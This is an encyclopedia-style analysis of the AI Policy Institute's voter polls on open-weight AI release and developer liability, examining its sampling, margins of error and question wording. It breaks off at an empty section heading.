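# AI Policy Institute polls on open-weight AI models and developer liability

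## The AI Policy Institute and how it polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American think tank that polls voters about artificial intelligence and uses the results to argue for regulating it. Daniel Colson founded it in 2023. AIPI often asks voters whether companies should release powerful AI models for anyone to download, and whether companies should be legally liable for the harm their models cause. It reports that most voters who take a side want tighter control in both areas. Critics, including defenders of open-source AI, say the wording of the questions produces those answers. The dispute was sharpest in 2024, when rival groups polled Californians on the same AI bill, SB 1047, using different wording.

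### Aims, people and money

AIPI introduced itself in August 2023 with a poll and a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. In the release, AIPI presented itself as a "go-to resource" on what Americans think about AI. It also wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", a role it would fill. It would channel how Americans feel and "pressure lawmakers to take action", and its core mission was to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns and wants regulation. It argued that politicians had an incentive to back "AI slowdown policies" because voters favoured them. AIPI changed that phrase to "responsible AI policies" in its second release from the same poll, but used "slowdown" again in its September 2023 release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*.

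AIPI announced what its polling would show before it had done much polling. That is a good reason to read the poll questions, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

Colson is still AIPI's executive director. He also founded and runs the AI Policy Network, which AIPI's website describes as a separate "advocacy and lobbying non-profit". The separation matters legally because AIPI is a charity, and US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do. The two organizations share people. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), which presented polls of battleground districts and states early that year, quotes Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy director, on "our polling" and gives his title at the Network. Beall is also AIPI's president, according to its 2026 funding appeal. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, put the Network's spending at $349,000 over the first three quarters of what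 was apparently its first year of federal lobbying. One of the issues it lobbied on was the "nonproliferation of advanced AI models", which bears directly on open release.

In the appeal, AIPI set its 2026 budget at $3.87 million, up from the $1.12 million it spent in 2025, with about a quarter going to polling, research and events. It defined success as a large rise in awareness of very advanced AI in Congress and among the public. AIPI's largest named backer is the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund.

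### Open weights and liability

Training an AI model sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw a faulty version. A company that releases an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, run the model privately and train it further, and further training can remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The main argument against open release is that nobody can recall or fix the downloaded copies if the model turns out to be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The argument for it is that it spreads the benefits and power of AI beyond a handful of companies. The AI Policy Institute presented versions of both arguments to respondents in its May 2024 *AIPI Survey*, but it used the term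 "open source" and explained it as public code, without mentioning weights.

Industry restated its side in an open letter of July 24, 2026. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft's longer version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that startups and universities can build on open models without paying to train their own, that competition lowers prices, and that customers keep control of their data. They also say that closed models can be breached too, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models. They grant that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or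 reverse, but they argue that prohibition is not the right response.

Both sides accept that release is permanent. They disagree about whether outside scrutiny and wider access to defensive tools are worth more than being able to withdraw a model. The answer could differ by danger, because a defender can use an open model to find and patch a software flaw, but there is no equally quick fix for a pathogen. It could also differ by model. AIPI's May 2024 question concerned "powerful" models, while the letter defends open weights in general, so a person could agree with much of both positions.

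The law can hold AI developers liable to different degrees. Suppose someone uses a model to write malware that shuts down a hospital. If only the user is liable, the hospital can sue only the attacker, who may have no money or be impossible to find. Under a negligence rule, it can also recover damages from the developer if it shows that the developer failed to take reasonable care, such as by skipping safety tests, and that this failure helped cause the damage. Under strict liability, the hospital has to show only that the model caused the harm in a way the law covers, even if the developer was careful. Strict liability spares courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a young industry, and it gives developers a reason to prevent harm in any way they can. But it also makes them pay for misuse they could not have foreseen. This would most affect developers of open-weight models, who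 cannot see what users do with the models. The Center for AI Policy, a different advocacy group, proposed strict liability only for "extreme model harms".

AIPI's published language does not specify one of these rules. Its September 2023 release refers to holding companies liable "for harms from technology they create", which could mean either negligence or strict liability. In the June 2026 questionnaire, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the option labelled "No regulation" makes users solely responsible for illegal activity.

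### How AIPI collects answers

YouGov, an established polling company, did the fieldwork for the first surveys, interviewing 1,001 voters online in July 2023 and 1,118 in early September. *Poll*, AIPI's note on its December 2023 survey, names no outside firm, and the May 2024 document gives only "web panels" as the source of its sample. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the institute designed and administered the June 2026 questionnaire itself and reached 1,007 likely voters through Cint Exchange, a marketplace that supplies respondents from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take online surveys rather than being drawn at random from the population.

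Such a sample never matches the electorate, so AIPI weights it. If graduates make up 60% of respondents but 40% of voters, each graduate's answers get a weight of two-thirds and everyone else's get a weight of 1.5. In June 2026 AIPI weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also included attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who click through without reading. AIPI gave less weight to the answers of people who failed these checks, but did not discard them.

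AIPI then publishes toplines, a document with the full questions and the percentages for each answer, overall and by party. Critics can quote AIPI's wording against it only because AIPI publishes the questions.

### What the margin of error covers

Each of these surveys comes with a margin of error, which is how far a percentage would usually vary because of chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of n people, at the usual 95% confidence level and a result near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), or about 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people.

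AIPI's May 2024 survey had 1,053 respondents, so the formula gives a margin of 3.0 points, but AIPI stated 4.9. Weighting probably explains the gap, because when some people count for much more than others, the result depends on fewer answers. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, or AAPOR (2016), describes the common correction in its guidance on opt-in samples. It multiplies the simple margin by √(1 + (s/m)²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights and m is their mean. For example, YouGov's March 2024 survey had 1,145 respondents and weights with a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.858, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The multiplier is therefore 1.32, which raises the simple margin from 2.9 points to 3.8, the figure YouGov printed.

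The sum also works backwards. A margin of 4.9 points is what a simple random sample of 400 people would give, because (0.98 / 0.049)² = 400. That is the effective sample of the May 2024 survey. The September 2023 YouGov poll, with 1,118 respondents and a margin of 3.2 points, has an effective sample of about 940. The same calculation for five of AIPI's national surveys gives this:

| Survey | Respondents | Stated margin | Margin before weighting | Effective sample |
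|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (YouGov) | 1,001 | ±3.3 | ±3.1 | about 880 |
| September 2023 (YouGov) | 1,118 | ±3.2 | ±2.9 | about 940 |
| December 2023 | 1,222 | ±4.2 | ±2.8 | about 540 |
| May 2024 | 1,053 | ±4.9 | ±3.0 | 400 |
| June 2026 (Cint) | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 | about 540 |

AIPI's later surveys are therefore less precise than their sample sizes suggest, and the party breakdowns are less precise still. If Republicans made up a third of the effective sample in May 2024, their figures would have a margin of error of roughly 8.5 points. This hardly matters for the headline results, because the leads AIPI reports on openness and liability are tens of points, too large to come from sampling error.

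A harder problem is that the margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample. Opt-in panels have no known selection probabilities, as Gallup points out, so the ordinary margin does not strictly apply. AAPOR used to discourage such margins, but since 2015 it has allowed them if the pollster describes the model behind the figure and how it checked the model's assumptions. The main assumption is that weighting has removed any difference between the panel and the public on the question asked. But people who take paid surveys online could feel differently about technology from others of the same age, education and vote, and weighting on those variables would not correct for that. AIPI publishes its weighting variables but not the calculation behind its margin. AAPOR's members amended their code again in June 2026, and AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) listed updated rules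 on precision for non-random samples among the proposals.

Pollsters disagree about how much this matters in practice. David Dutwin has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a panel recruited by random sampling. Even so, he grants in *It's Time to Be Honest* (2025) that opt-in samples often come close to known national figures, and says the problems are in subgroups such as adults under 30. Gary Langer, who heads a polling firm, is much harsher in *Opt-in Online Research* (2026). He told AAPOR's 2026 conference that marketplaces such as Cint list hundreds of panels, and that he could find no details on how they are recruited or managed. He cited research by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI bots in 6% to nearly 20% of cases on most of the panels they examined, and 41% on one. He also quoted a finding by Pape and Price that question wording sways answers more in opt-in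 panels than in randomly recruited ones. If that holds generally, AIPI's choice of panel could enlarge any effect its wording has.

AIPI supports the quality of its panels with a comparison from 2023, when it commissioned YouGov to put a set of AIPI's questions to the same target population in identical words. AIPI reports that the results "tracked closely", which is some evidence that its respondents were not unusual. This evidence is limited because AIPI's 2026 account gives no item-by-item figures and the comparison predates most of the bot research Langer cites. YouGov also draws on people who volunteer for its panel, so the comparison would not reveal a bias common to people who join survey panels.

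The comparison also could not have revealed a leading question. Both groups read the same words, so a phrase that pushed AIPI's respondents towards an answer would have pushed YouGov's the same way. To measure that effect, a pollster has to give random halves of one sample different versions of the question. AIPI says it used such split-sample experiments for some subjects in June 2026. It also says it reviewed its questions internally for neutral order and balanced framing.

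## What AIPI asked about open release and liability, and what voters answered

### Two direct questions on open release

AIPI asked voters directly about open release in September 2023 and again in May 2024. YouGov interviewed 1,118 voters for the first survey from September 2 to 6. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed open sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it, and the remaining 30% took neither side. AIPI's headline of a "2:1 margin" is accurate, though opponents made up slightly less than half the sample.

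The AI Policy Institute published the full wording of the second question, which it put to 1,053 people on May 3, 2024. AIPI described a debate about open source AI models, which it defined as models with public code that anyone can use and alter. It told respondents that supporters say making powerful models public democratizes AI by giving its power and benefits to the masses instead of a few entities. It then said opponents argue that these models are becoming dangerous, that bad actors could use them to build biological weapons or spread propaganda, and that powerful models "must be controlled". Finally, it asked, "Should we open source powerful AI models?" 56% said no, 15% said yes and 29% said they didn't know. Among people who took a side, 79% said no, up from 67% in 2023.

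A "no" is ambiguous because the question doesn't specify who "we" are. One respondent might answer no because they think companies are unwise to publish their models, and another because they want Congress to forbid it. AIPI also left "powerful" undefined, so the result doesn't show at what level of capability voters would want releases to stop.

In a note to the 2023 release, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) explained that open sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights. It expected that most respondents would not know that term, so it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision". But code and weights are different. A company can publish the code that trains a model and keep the weights, so that nobody can download the finished model. A respondent who took AIPI's definition literally was judging something less risky than an open-weight release, but also less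 useful to the people who want one. Few respondents probably drew the distinction, and AIPI's choice seems reasonable for a general audience.

### Did opposition grow?

Opposition rose by nine points between the two surveys and support fell by eight. The surveys' margins of error, 3.2 and 4.9 points, give a combined margin of about 5.9 points (√(3.2² + 4.9²)). The rise in opposition is larger than that, so sampling chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

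But the surveys differed in other ways. YouGov supplied the respondents in 2023, while AIPI used unnamed web panels in 2024. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, records the 2023 answer options as "we should open source powerful AI models" and its opposite, which match those from 2024. As in 2024, respondents read brief arguments before answering, but the list doesn't reproduce the arguments, so they may have differed between the two surveys.

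Other questions that AIPI repeated provide one test of the new panel's effect. If the 2024 panel were simply more worried about AI, its answers should be more restrictive on all of them. The table compares the May 2024 figures with September 2023 figures from two AIPI releases six days apart and, for the last three rows, with July 2023 figures that AI Impacts lists.

| Answer | 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
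| We should not open source powerful AI models | 47% | 56% |
| Focus on unknown, more dangerous threats over known, weaker ones | 46% | 53% |
| Keeping AI from bad actors matters more than giving everyone its benefits | 65% | 66% |
| Restrict Chinese companies' access to US cloud computing | 73% | 61% |
| "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence" | 55% | 53% |
| Tech executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves | 82% | 73% |
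| Stopping or greatly slowing AI progress would be good | 62% | 50% |

The 2024 respondents were less keen to slow AI down and less distrustful of executives, so greater anxiety about AI in general can't explain why more of them opposed open release. The increase could reflect a real change of opinion about powerful models, a change in the arguments AIPI showed, or a difference between the panels specific to this subject. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

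A single survey with a few hundred Republicans is thin evidence that they oppose open release much more than Democrats do. In May 2024, 74% of Republicans opposed open sourcing powerful models and 5% supported it, while Democrats split 48% to 25% and independents 48% to 15%. But the Republicans in this sample were unusually wary of AI in general, with 76% agreeing that stopping or slowing it would be good, compared with 43% of Democrats. Support for a ban on exporting powerful models to adversaries was 16 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in May 2024, but only four points higher when AIPI repeated the question in January 2025.

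### Later polls that touched on open models

AIPI's later polls addressed the subject indirectly. In late June 2024 it surveyed 1,040 Americans, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, and shared the results with TIME, which wrote that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI but gave no figure. The closest result in the article is that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME describes the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A closed model that anyone can pay to use could also be such a tool, so a voter could choose this answer without having a view on open weights.

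A month later, the free-speech argument for open models came up because JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, had made it. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reported for Politico on an AIPI poll that asked nearly 1,000 people whether they would rather have tightly secured models, as a guard against China, or models with weaker security that might do more for free speech. Respondents preferred security by 43 points. Robertson took this as a sign that few people share the free-speech case for open source. That goes a bit far, since AIPI's question presented the freer models as less secure, which many defenders of open models dispute.

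Robertson also reported that 31% of Trump voters agreed with Vance that open source was an answer to political bias in AI, a share he called "lackluster". In May, 5% of Republicans had favored open sourcing powerful models. Trump voters and Republicans are slightly different groups, both samples were small, and Robertson gives no figure for those who disagreed with Vance. Still, a 26-point difference in under three months looks more like an effect of the question than a change in opinion. The argument for openness in May was about spreading power among the masses, while in July it was about political bias, which many Republicans already complained of.

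AIPI has also asked several times about making it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries. In May 2024, 64% supported this and 13% opposed it. In June, 63% supported it and 14% opposed it. In January 2025, 63% supported it, 15% opposed it and 23% didn't know. The January figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines*, a survey of 1,228 people from January 19 to 21, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. In May and January, the question included the objection that export controls would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models".

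A strict export ban on powerful models would seem to rule out publishing their weights, because people in China could download them too. Respondents may not have made this connection. AIPI mentioned open source only as one of several objections, alongside the burden on small companies and the cost of AI, and most people who backed the ban were probably thinking about China.

AIPI did not ask in its January 2025, January 2026 or June 2026 questionnaires whether companies should release models openly. It came closest in June 2026 with a question on requiring developers to protect proprietary AI from foreign governments, which 70% supported and 14% opposed. That question concerns theft from companies that want to keep their models closed. The latest direct figure on open release in these surveys is therefore from May 2024, more than two years before the industry's open letter defending open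 weights.

### Questions about liability

AIPI has asked about liability more often than about open release, and in more varied forms. All the surveys in this table are national except the last, which covered ten swing House districts. The final column is the remainder after the two reported answers, including "not sure" where AIPI offered it.

| Field dates | Respondents and margin | What AIPI asked about | Developer liable | Opposed | Rest |
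|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2–6, 2023 | 1,118 (±3.2) | Harms from technology that AI companies create | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| Nov. 29–30, 2023 | 1,238 (±3.9) | A model used to make nude images without consent | 68% | not given | – |
| | | A model used to create a new virus | 74% | not given | – |
| | | A model used to discriminate by race in hiring | 75% | not given | – |
| Feb. 12, 2024 | 1,103 (±4.6) | A person creates a virus with a model's help | 67% | 13% | 20% |
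| | | Models used to generate fake political content | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| | | A law on liability for political deepfakes | 70% | 13% | 17% |
| March 25–26, 2024 | 1,114 (±5.1) | Accountability for preventing harm to bystanders, misuse, and leaked or stolen code | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| Jan. 17–21, 2026 | 2,830 (±2.4) | Legal responsibility when models are used to cause serious harm | 68% | 15% | 17% |

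Support is high in every row, but the rows describe different legal rules. The September 2023 question, as the AI Policy Institute reported it, is the broadest because it covers any harm from the technology, whether or not anyone misused it.

The November 2023 questions also covered users' liability. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* opens by reporting that a majority would hold both the company and the user liable when someone commits a crime with AI. Further down, the same release summarizes the results differently, saying that respondents want liability for developers, "not end users". In the earlier example of malware that shuts down a hospital, the hospital could sue both the attacker and the developer under the first position, but only the developer under the second. The first is a much more plausible description of what voters think. The hiring figure is also unclear. The release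 says 75% consider the company liable "if they use a model" to discriminate, which could refer to an employer and would then be a result about users.

The February 2024 release has a similar problem. The AI Policy Institute reported that 67% of respondents would hold the company liable if an individual used its model to help create a virus. The release says in one place that 13% think only the individual should be liable, and in another that they think the company should not be. Choosing between "the company" and "just the individual" is a different decision from answering yes or no about the company, even if the two views could be much the same in practice.

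Deepfakes were in the news when AIPI ran this survey because someone had sent New Hampshire voters a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. The table shows that 84% thought companies should be liable when people use their models to make fake political content, while 70% supported a law making them liable. AIPI also reported that 75% supported holding developers liable when AI content is used for scams and deceptive politics. For ElevenLabs, whose technology was used in the robocall, 66% supported liability and 14% opposed it. The opening of AIPI's release puts support for ElevenLabs' liability above 80%, which contradicts the release's own list. That figure probably comes from the 84% on the general question.

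Support among the same people on the same day ranged from 66% to 84% across closely related questions. People agree more readily that companies should pay in general than they back a particular bill or a lawsuit against a particular company. Even the lowest figure is a large majority, but quoting the highest as support for a bill would overstate that support by 14 points.

The March 2024 question, from the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, is about accountability for prevention, which a regulator could enforce with inspections and fines, without any victim going to court. The question also combines several duties, so someone who thinks a company should guard its code from thieves but not answer for every misuse by a customer has to accept or reject them all. One of the duties is to prevent code leaks, but open-weight developers deliberately publish what this duty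 would require them to protect. Of the voters polled, 69% were in favor and only 6% were opposed, but it is unlikely that many of the 69% meant to rule out open release.

### What a developer must have done wrong

These questions mostly leave out fault, which distinguishes negligence from strict liability. A respondent who favors either rule can say yes to nearly every question in the table. The March 2024 wording comes closer than most to addressing fault because it refers to prevention, but it leaves open how hard a developer must try and what happens if every reasonable precaution fails.

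The AI Policy Institute's January 2026 survey, *Generic Toplines* (2026), asked about making AI companies legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm, such as bioweapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and mass casualties. AIPI told respondents that supporters say this would lead to safer systems and help victims get justice, while critics say it could stifle innovation, invite frivolous lawsuits and unfairly punish developers for what bad actors do. The last point is the central objection to strict liability, but 68% still supported the policy, including 74% of Democrats, 67% of Republicans and 64% of independents.

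Later in the same survey, AIPI described a bill that would reduce liability for companies that voluntarily test their most powerful systems before release, including for whether bad actors could weaponize them. Companies that failed the tests would get no protection. The bill had 58% support and 23% opposition, with 19% unsure. Unlike the earlier questions, this one made a developer's liability depend on its conduct. Since 68% had supported holding developers responsible for serious misuse, at least 26% of the sample must have supported both proposals. That combination is closer to a negligence rule than to strict liability, although passing a set of tests is a cruder standard than reasonable care.

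The districts polled are politically balanced, with Democrats and Republicans each making up 34% of the sample, but the poll was not national. AIPI's arguments against the second bill were that it could slow American AI and help China. It left out the more obvious objection, that victims would find it harder to sue. Opposition might have been higher had that argument been included.

In its June 2026 national survey, AIPI asked voters to choose between "no regulation", which 8% chose, and "regulatory guardrails", which 78% chose; 14% were unsure. The survey had no separate question on liability, but AIPI defined "no regulation" as an approach in which models face no regulatory requirements and users bear all responsibility for illegal activity. It defined "guardrails" as mandatory safety and security measures, without mentioning who would pay for harm.

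A country could require safety measures and hold only users responsible for crimes, or it could impose no safety rules and let victims sue developers, but the survey offered neither combination. In its report on the survey, the AI Policy Institute interprets the result as support for mandatory standards. That is fair, but the result doesn't show that only 8% want users to carry the liability. When AIPI kept the text of "no regulation" and replaced guardrails with a temporary ban on more powerful AI, the share choosing "no regulation" rose from 8% to 17%. The same change raised it from 7% to 18% in January 2025, and from 8% to 20% in the swing districts a year later. Many people evidently pick an option because they dislike the alternative more, and their view of who should pay for harm may not affect their choice.

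### From "bad actors" to "America's enemies"

AIPI has also asked voters whether to prioritize keeping AI out of the wrong hands or making its benefits widely available, a choice closely related to the debate over open release. The question's wording has changed over the years. The January 2026 row again covers only the swing districts.

| Survey | Restrictive goal | Other goal | Restrictive | Other | Rest |
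|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2023 | Keep AI from bad actors | Provide AI's benefits to everyone | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Keep dangerous models from bad actors | Provide AI's benefits to everyone | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| Jan. 2025 | Keep powerful models from America's enemies | Give developers freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Jan. 2026 | Keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain the country's strategic advantage | Same as Jan. 2025 | 69% | 21% | 11% |
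| June 2026 | Same as Jan. 2026 | Same as Jan. 2025 | 71% | 17% | 12% |

The share of voters giving the restrictive answer fell by 14 points during 2024 and then rose by 19 by June 2026. Both changes are well beyond the combined margins of error, about 6.0 and 5.5 points, but both coincide with new wording. Between surveys with the same or nearly the same wording, the share moved by only one point and by two. Opinion may really have shifted in 2025, and the gaps between surveys differ in length, so this doesn't prove that the new wording caused the changes. Still, the difference between 65% in 2023 and 71% in 2026 isn't enough to conclude that voters have become more restrictive. AIPI also reported that the restrictive goal won by about four to one in its February 2026 poll of eight states with competitive Senate races, but its release gives no result on open weights or developer liability.

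A March 2024 variant of the question asked respondents to choose between a slower, controlled approach that keeps society safe and giving everyone the freedom to use and benefit from AI as soon as possible. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) broke down the answers by how important respondents thought the technology was. Of those who called AI uniquely powerful (59% of the sample), 91% chose the controlled approach, as did 78% of those who expected only modest changes (19% of the sample). AIPI concluded that people will want more restrictions as AI grows more powerful. That could be right, but the poll compared different people at one time, and those who already worry about AI may be more likely to call it powerful.

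The later wording also moved the question away from open release. The earlier phrase, "benefits to everyone", was close to what defenders of open models say they want, while "freedom to innovate" is about developers' freedom, including that of developers who keep their models closed. The restrictive answer cited "maintaining America's strategic advantage", which is also a stated goal of the companies behind the 2026 open letter, who argue that open weights support American leadership in AI. A voter who agreed with that letter could therefore have chosen the restrictive answer in June 2026.

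## The criticism that the wording is leading

### Who has made the charge

There is little published criticism of AIPI's wording. A Wikipedia editor called its surveys "push polls". A forum commenter who was not hostile to AIPI's cause thought many of the longer questions in one survey tilted somewhat towards caution. The commenter had no such complaint about the short questions and doubted that rewording could reverse the results.

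In September 2024, the AI Policy Institute acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research" on California's AI bill in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, but didn't name the critics or describe their objections. It responded by writing that poll's questions with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI.

Brian Chau opposed the same bill as a threat to open-source AI and had an obvious reason to attack AIPI's polls, but he did not mention them in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*. In that article, he accused the bill's supporters of "dirty tricks" and asserted that the public was rapidly turning against them, which the polls contradict.

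The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made the same criticism at length of a different pollster. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), it accused Blue Rose Research, which had tested messages for Democratic candidates, of using "leading questions and false choices". But ITIF also granted that the public's underlying anxieties about AI were not manufactured. AIPI's wording might similarly exaggerate a worry that people already have.

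### Why these are not push polls

"Push poll" is the wrong term for AIPI's surveys. AAPOR, the pollsters' association, uses it for political campaigning disguised as research, in which callers put damaging claims to as many voters as possible and have little interest in the answers. AIPI interviews about a thousand people at a time, weights their answers and publishes them. Persuading so few people would achieve almost nothing, and AIPI's real audience is the lawmakers who see the results.

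People in the California dispute used the term loosely for any slanted question. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used it for a poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, The American Prospect reported in August 2024.

A pollster can write a leading question by accident. Respondents who sense which answer the pollster wants may give it, which researchers call a demand effect. Cauldron LLC's *Accidentally Leading Respondents* suggests checking whether a respondent could guess the views of the person who wrote the question.

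### The May 2024 question on open release

Taken alone, the AI Policy Institute's question about open-sourcing powerful models is fairly balanced. The institute put the supporters' case first and gave it 39 words, against 35 for the opponents. It listed "yes" as the first answer and offered "don't know".

The arguments themselves are less even, because the harms cited by opponents were concrete while the benefits cited by supporters were abstract. Most people can picture a biological weapon, but they may struggle to say what they would personally gain from distributed power. AIPI could have made the benefits just as concrete by mentioning a small company that builds a product without paying a large one, or a hospital that keeps patients' records private by running a model on its own computers.

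AIPI also used the word "powerful" four times without defining it. Respondents read in the opponents' case that these models were increasingly dangerous, so they could easily have taken "powerful" to mean "dangerous". Immediately before the question, they read that such models "must be controlled".

Still, AIPI did not present the strongest case against open weights, because it left out opponents' main argument, that nobody can undo a release. Leaving out biological weapons would have been unfair, since they are central to the debate. Better arguments for openness would have fixed the imbalance.

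The order of the questions adds to the problem. Just before the open-source question, AIPI asked about banning exports of powerful models and told respondents that terrorists could use such models to launch cyber and biological attacks on the United States. If respondents saw the questions in their published order, they read about biological attacks twice in a row. Earlier, AIPI had asked whether they felt afraid of AI, and whether its biggest effect would be economic growth or the destruction of good jobs. A respondent could guess AIPI's views more easily from the whole questionnaire than from the open-source question alone, although the export question also included an objection about open-source models, which was a cue in the other direction.

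Opponents of open release led by 56% to 15%. To create that lead from an even split, the wording and order would have had to move about 21% of the sample from "yes" to "no", which is more than a third of everyone who said "no". That seems unlikely. But a shift of only seven points would be enough to turn a minority into a majority, so the claim that most voters oppose open release is much less certain than the claim that opponents outnumber supporters.

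### The effect of the answers on offer

Another pair of questions in the May 2024 survey shows how much a result can depend on the available answers. When AIPI asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, 83% chose slower. When it asked whether stopping or significantly slowing progress would be a good thing, 50% agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were unsure. So at least 33% of the sample chose "slower" without agreeing that stopping or significantly slowing progress would be good.

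These answers are consistent, since someone can want a slightly slower pace and oppose a drastic slowdown. But the first question had no option for people who were happy with the current pace or had no opinion. Quoting 83% as the share of voters who want to slow AI down would count those people as supporters of a slowdown.

Pollsters without AIPI's agenda get similar results when they offer only two answers. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). When Fox asked in January 2026 whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 59% said too quickly and 33% said about right (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The subject of the question also changed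 slightly, but much of the drop probably came from adding the middle option.

A few words can affect poll answers even when there is a middle option. In mid-September 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked what American AI companies should do about the speed of development, and 55% said they should stop or slow down. About a week later, 77% said the same in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both pollsters offered four answers, but Quinnipiac's first two were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". That phrase gives respondents a reason for caution and makes the slowdown sound temporary. The pollsters also drew their samples differently, so the phrase may not account for the whole 22-point gap.

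The effect is even larger in AIPI's June 2026 survey, which asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's systems, in almost identical words each time. The ban won 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The survey also found that 57% wanted to keep new data centers out of their community when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centers with guardrails. AIPI reported both drops and interpreted support for the ban mostly as opposition to having no rules.

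A more serious weakness in the open-release question than its mention of biological weapons is that AIPI offered no intermediate policy, such as allowing a company to release a powerful model after independent testers had found it safe. Some of the 56% who said "no" and some of the 15% who said "yes" might have preferred that. The result shows which of two positions voters preferred, but not how many would accept a conditional release.

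### AIPI's reply

The AI Policy Institute addressed the effect of wording in its June 2026 report. It wrote that it had asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight framings and that support ranged from 59% to 78%. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least 5 to 2 in every framing. The table lists these results with the arguments against oversight that respondents read.

| What AIPI asked about | Oversight | Other side | Case against oversight in the question |
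|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
| A focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Need to innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
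| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| A formal review process created by executive order | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Too much influence over private companies, slower AI development |

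The results are good evidence that voters favor oversight even after reading objections to it. But they do not measure the effect of wording, because the eight questions describe different policies. A voter might want the government to set safety standards but not to test models itself. A difference in support between those two questions could therefore come from the policy, the wording or both.

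AIPI wrote that each option in its forced choices faced its "strongest objection", but two of the questions in the table contain no objection to oversight. One of them produced the highest figure, 78%. In that question, AIPI described guardrails as a way to prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, but gave no matching benefit for the unregulated option. The other produced 65%, in the middle of the range, so leaving out objections doesn't always lead to a high figure.

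AIPI attributed the range from 59% to 78% to its split-sample experiments. Such an experiment would be a strong answer to the critics, but the full questionnaire doesn't show one. AIPI marked the questions about 2024 vote and party leaning as going to only part of the sample, and didn't mark any of the eight oversight questions that way. It may have left the split out of the document. But if everyone answered all eight, there was no experiment, and people who had backed a safety review once may have backed it again partly to be consistent.

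AIPI also wrote that the survey had "no advocacy-push items", but at least one question was leading. It asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it grows more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. 84% agreed. AIPI's opponents dispute the first claim, and someone who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately.

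YouGov ran a much cleaner test in April 2023, before AIPI existed. It divided respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% in the group that saw only the question, 61% in the group that first read the case for a pause, and 60% in the group that read the cases for and against. Because the policy stayed the same, any effect of the added text should have changed the level of support, which hardly differed between the groups. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to matter little, at least in the versions it tested.

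That result only partly supports AIPI. In one version, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and an appeal to experts may affect people less than the threat of a biological weapon. Trump voters also responded more warmly to open source when AIPI tied it to political bias, which suggests that some arguments do affect answers.

None of the eight questions in AIPI's reply concerned open release or liability. The study therefore helps defend AIPI's findings on safety testing, but it does not address the criticism of the May 2024 question.

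### What other pollsters found

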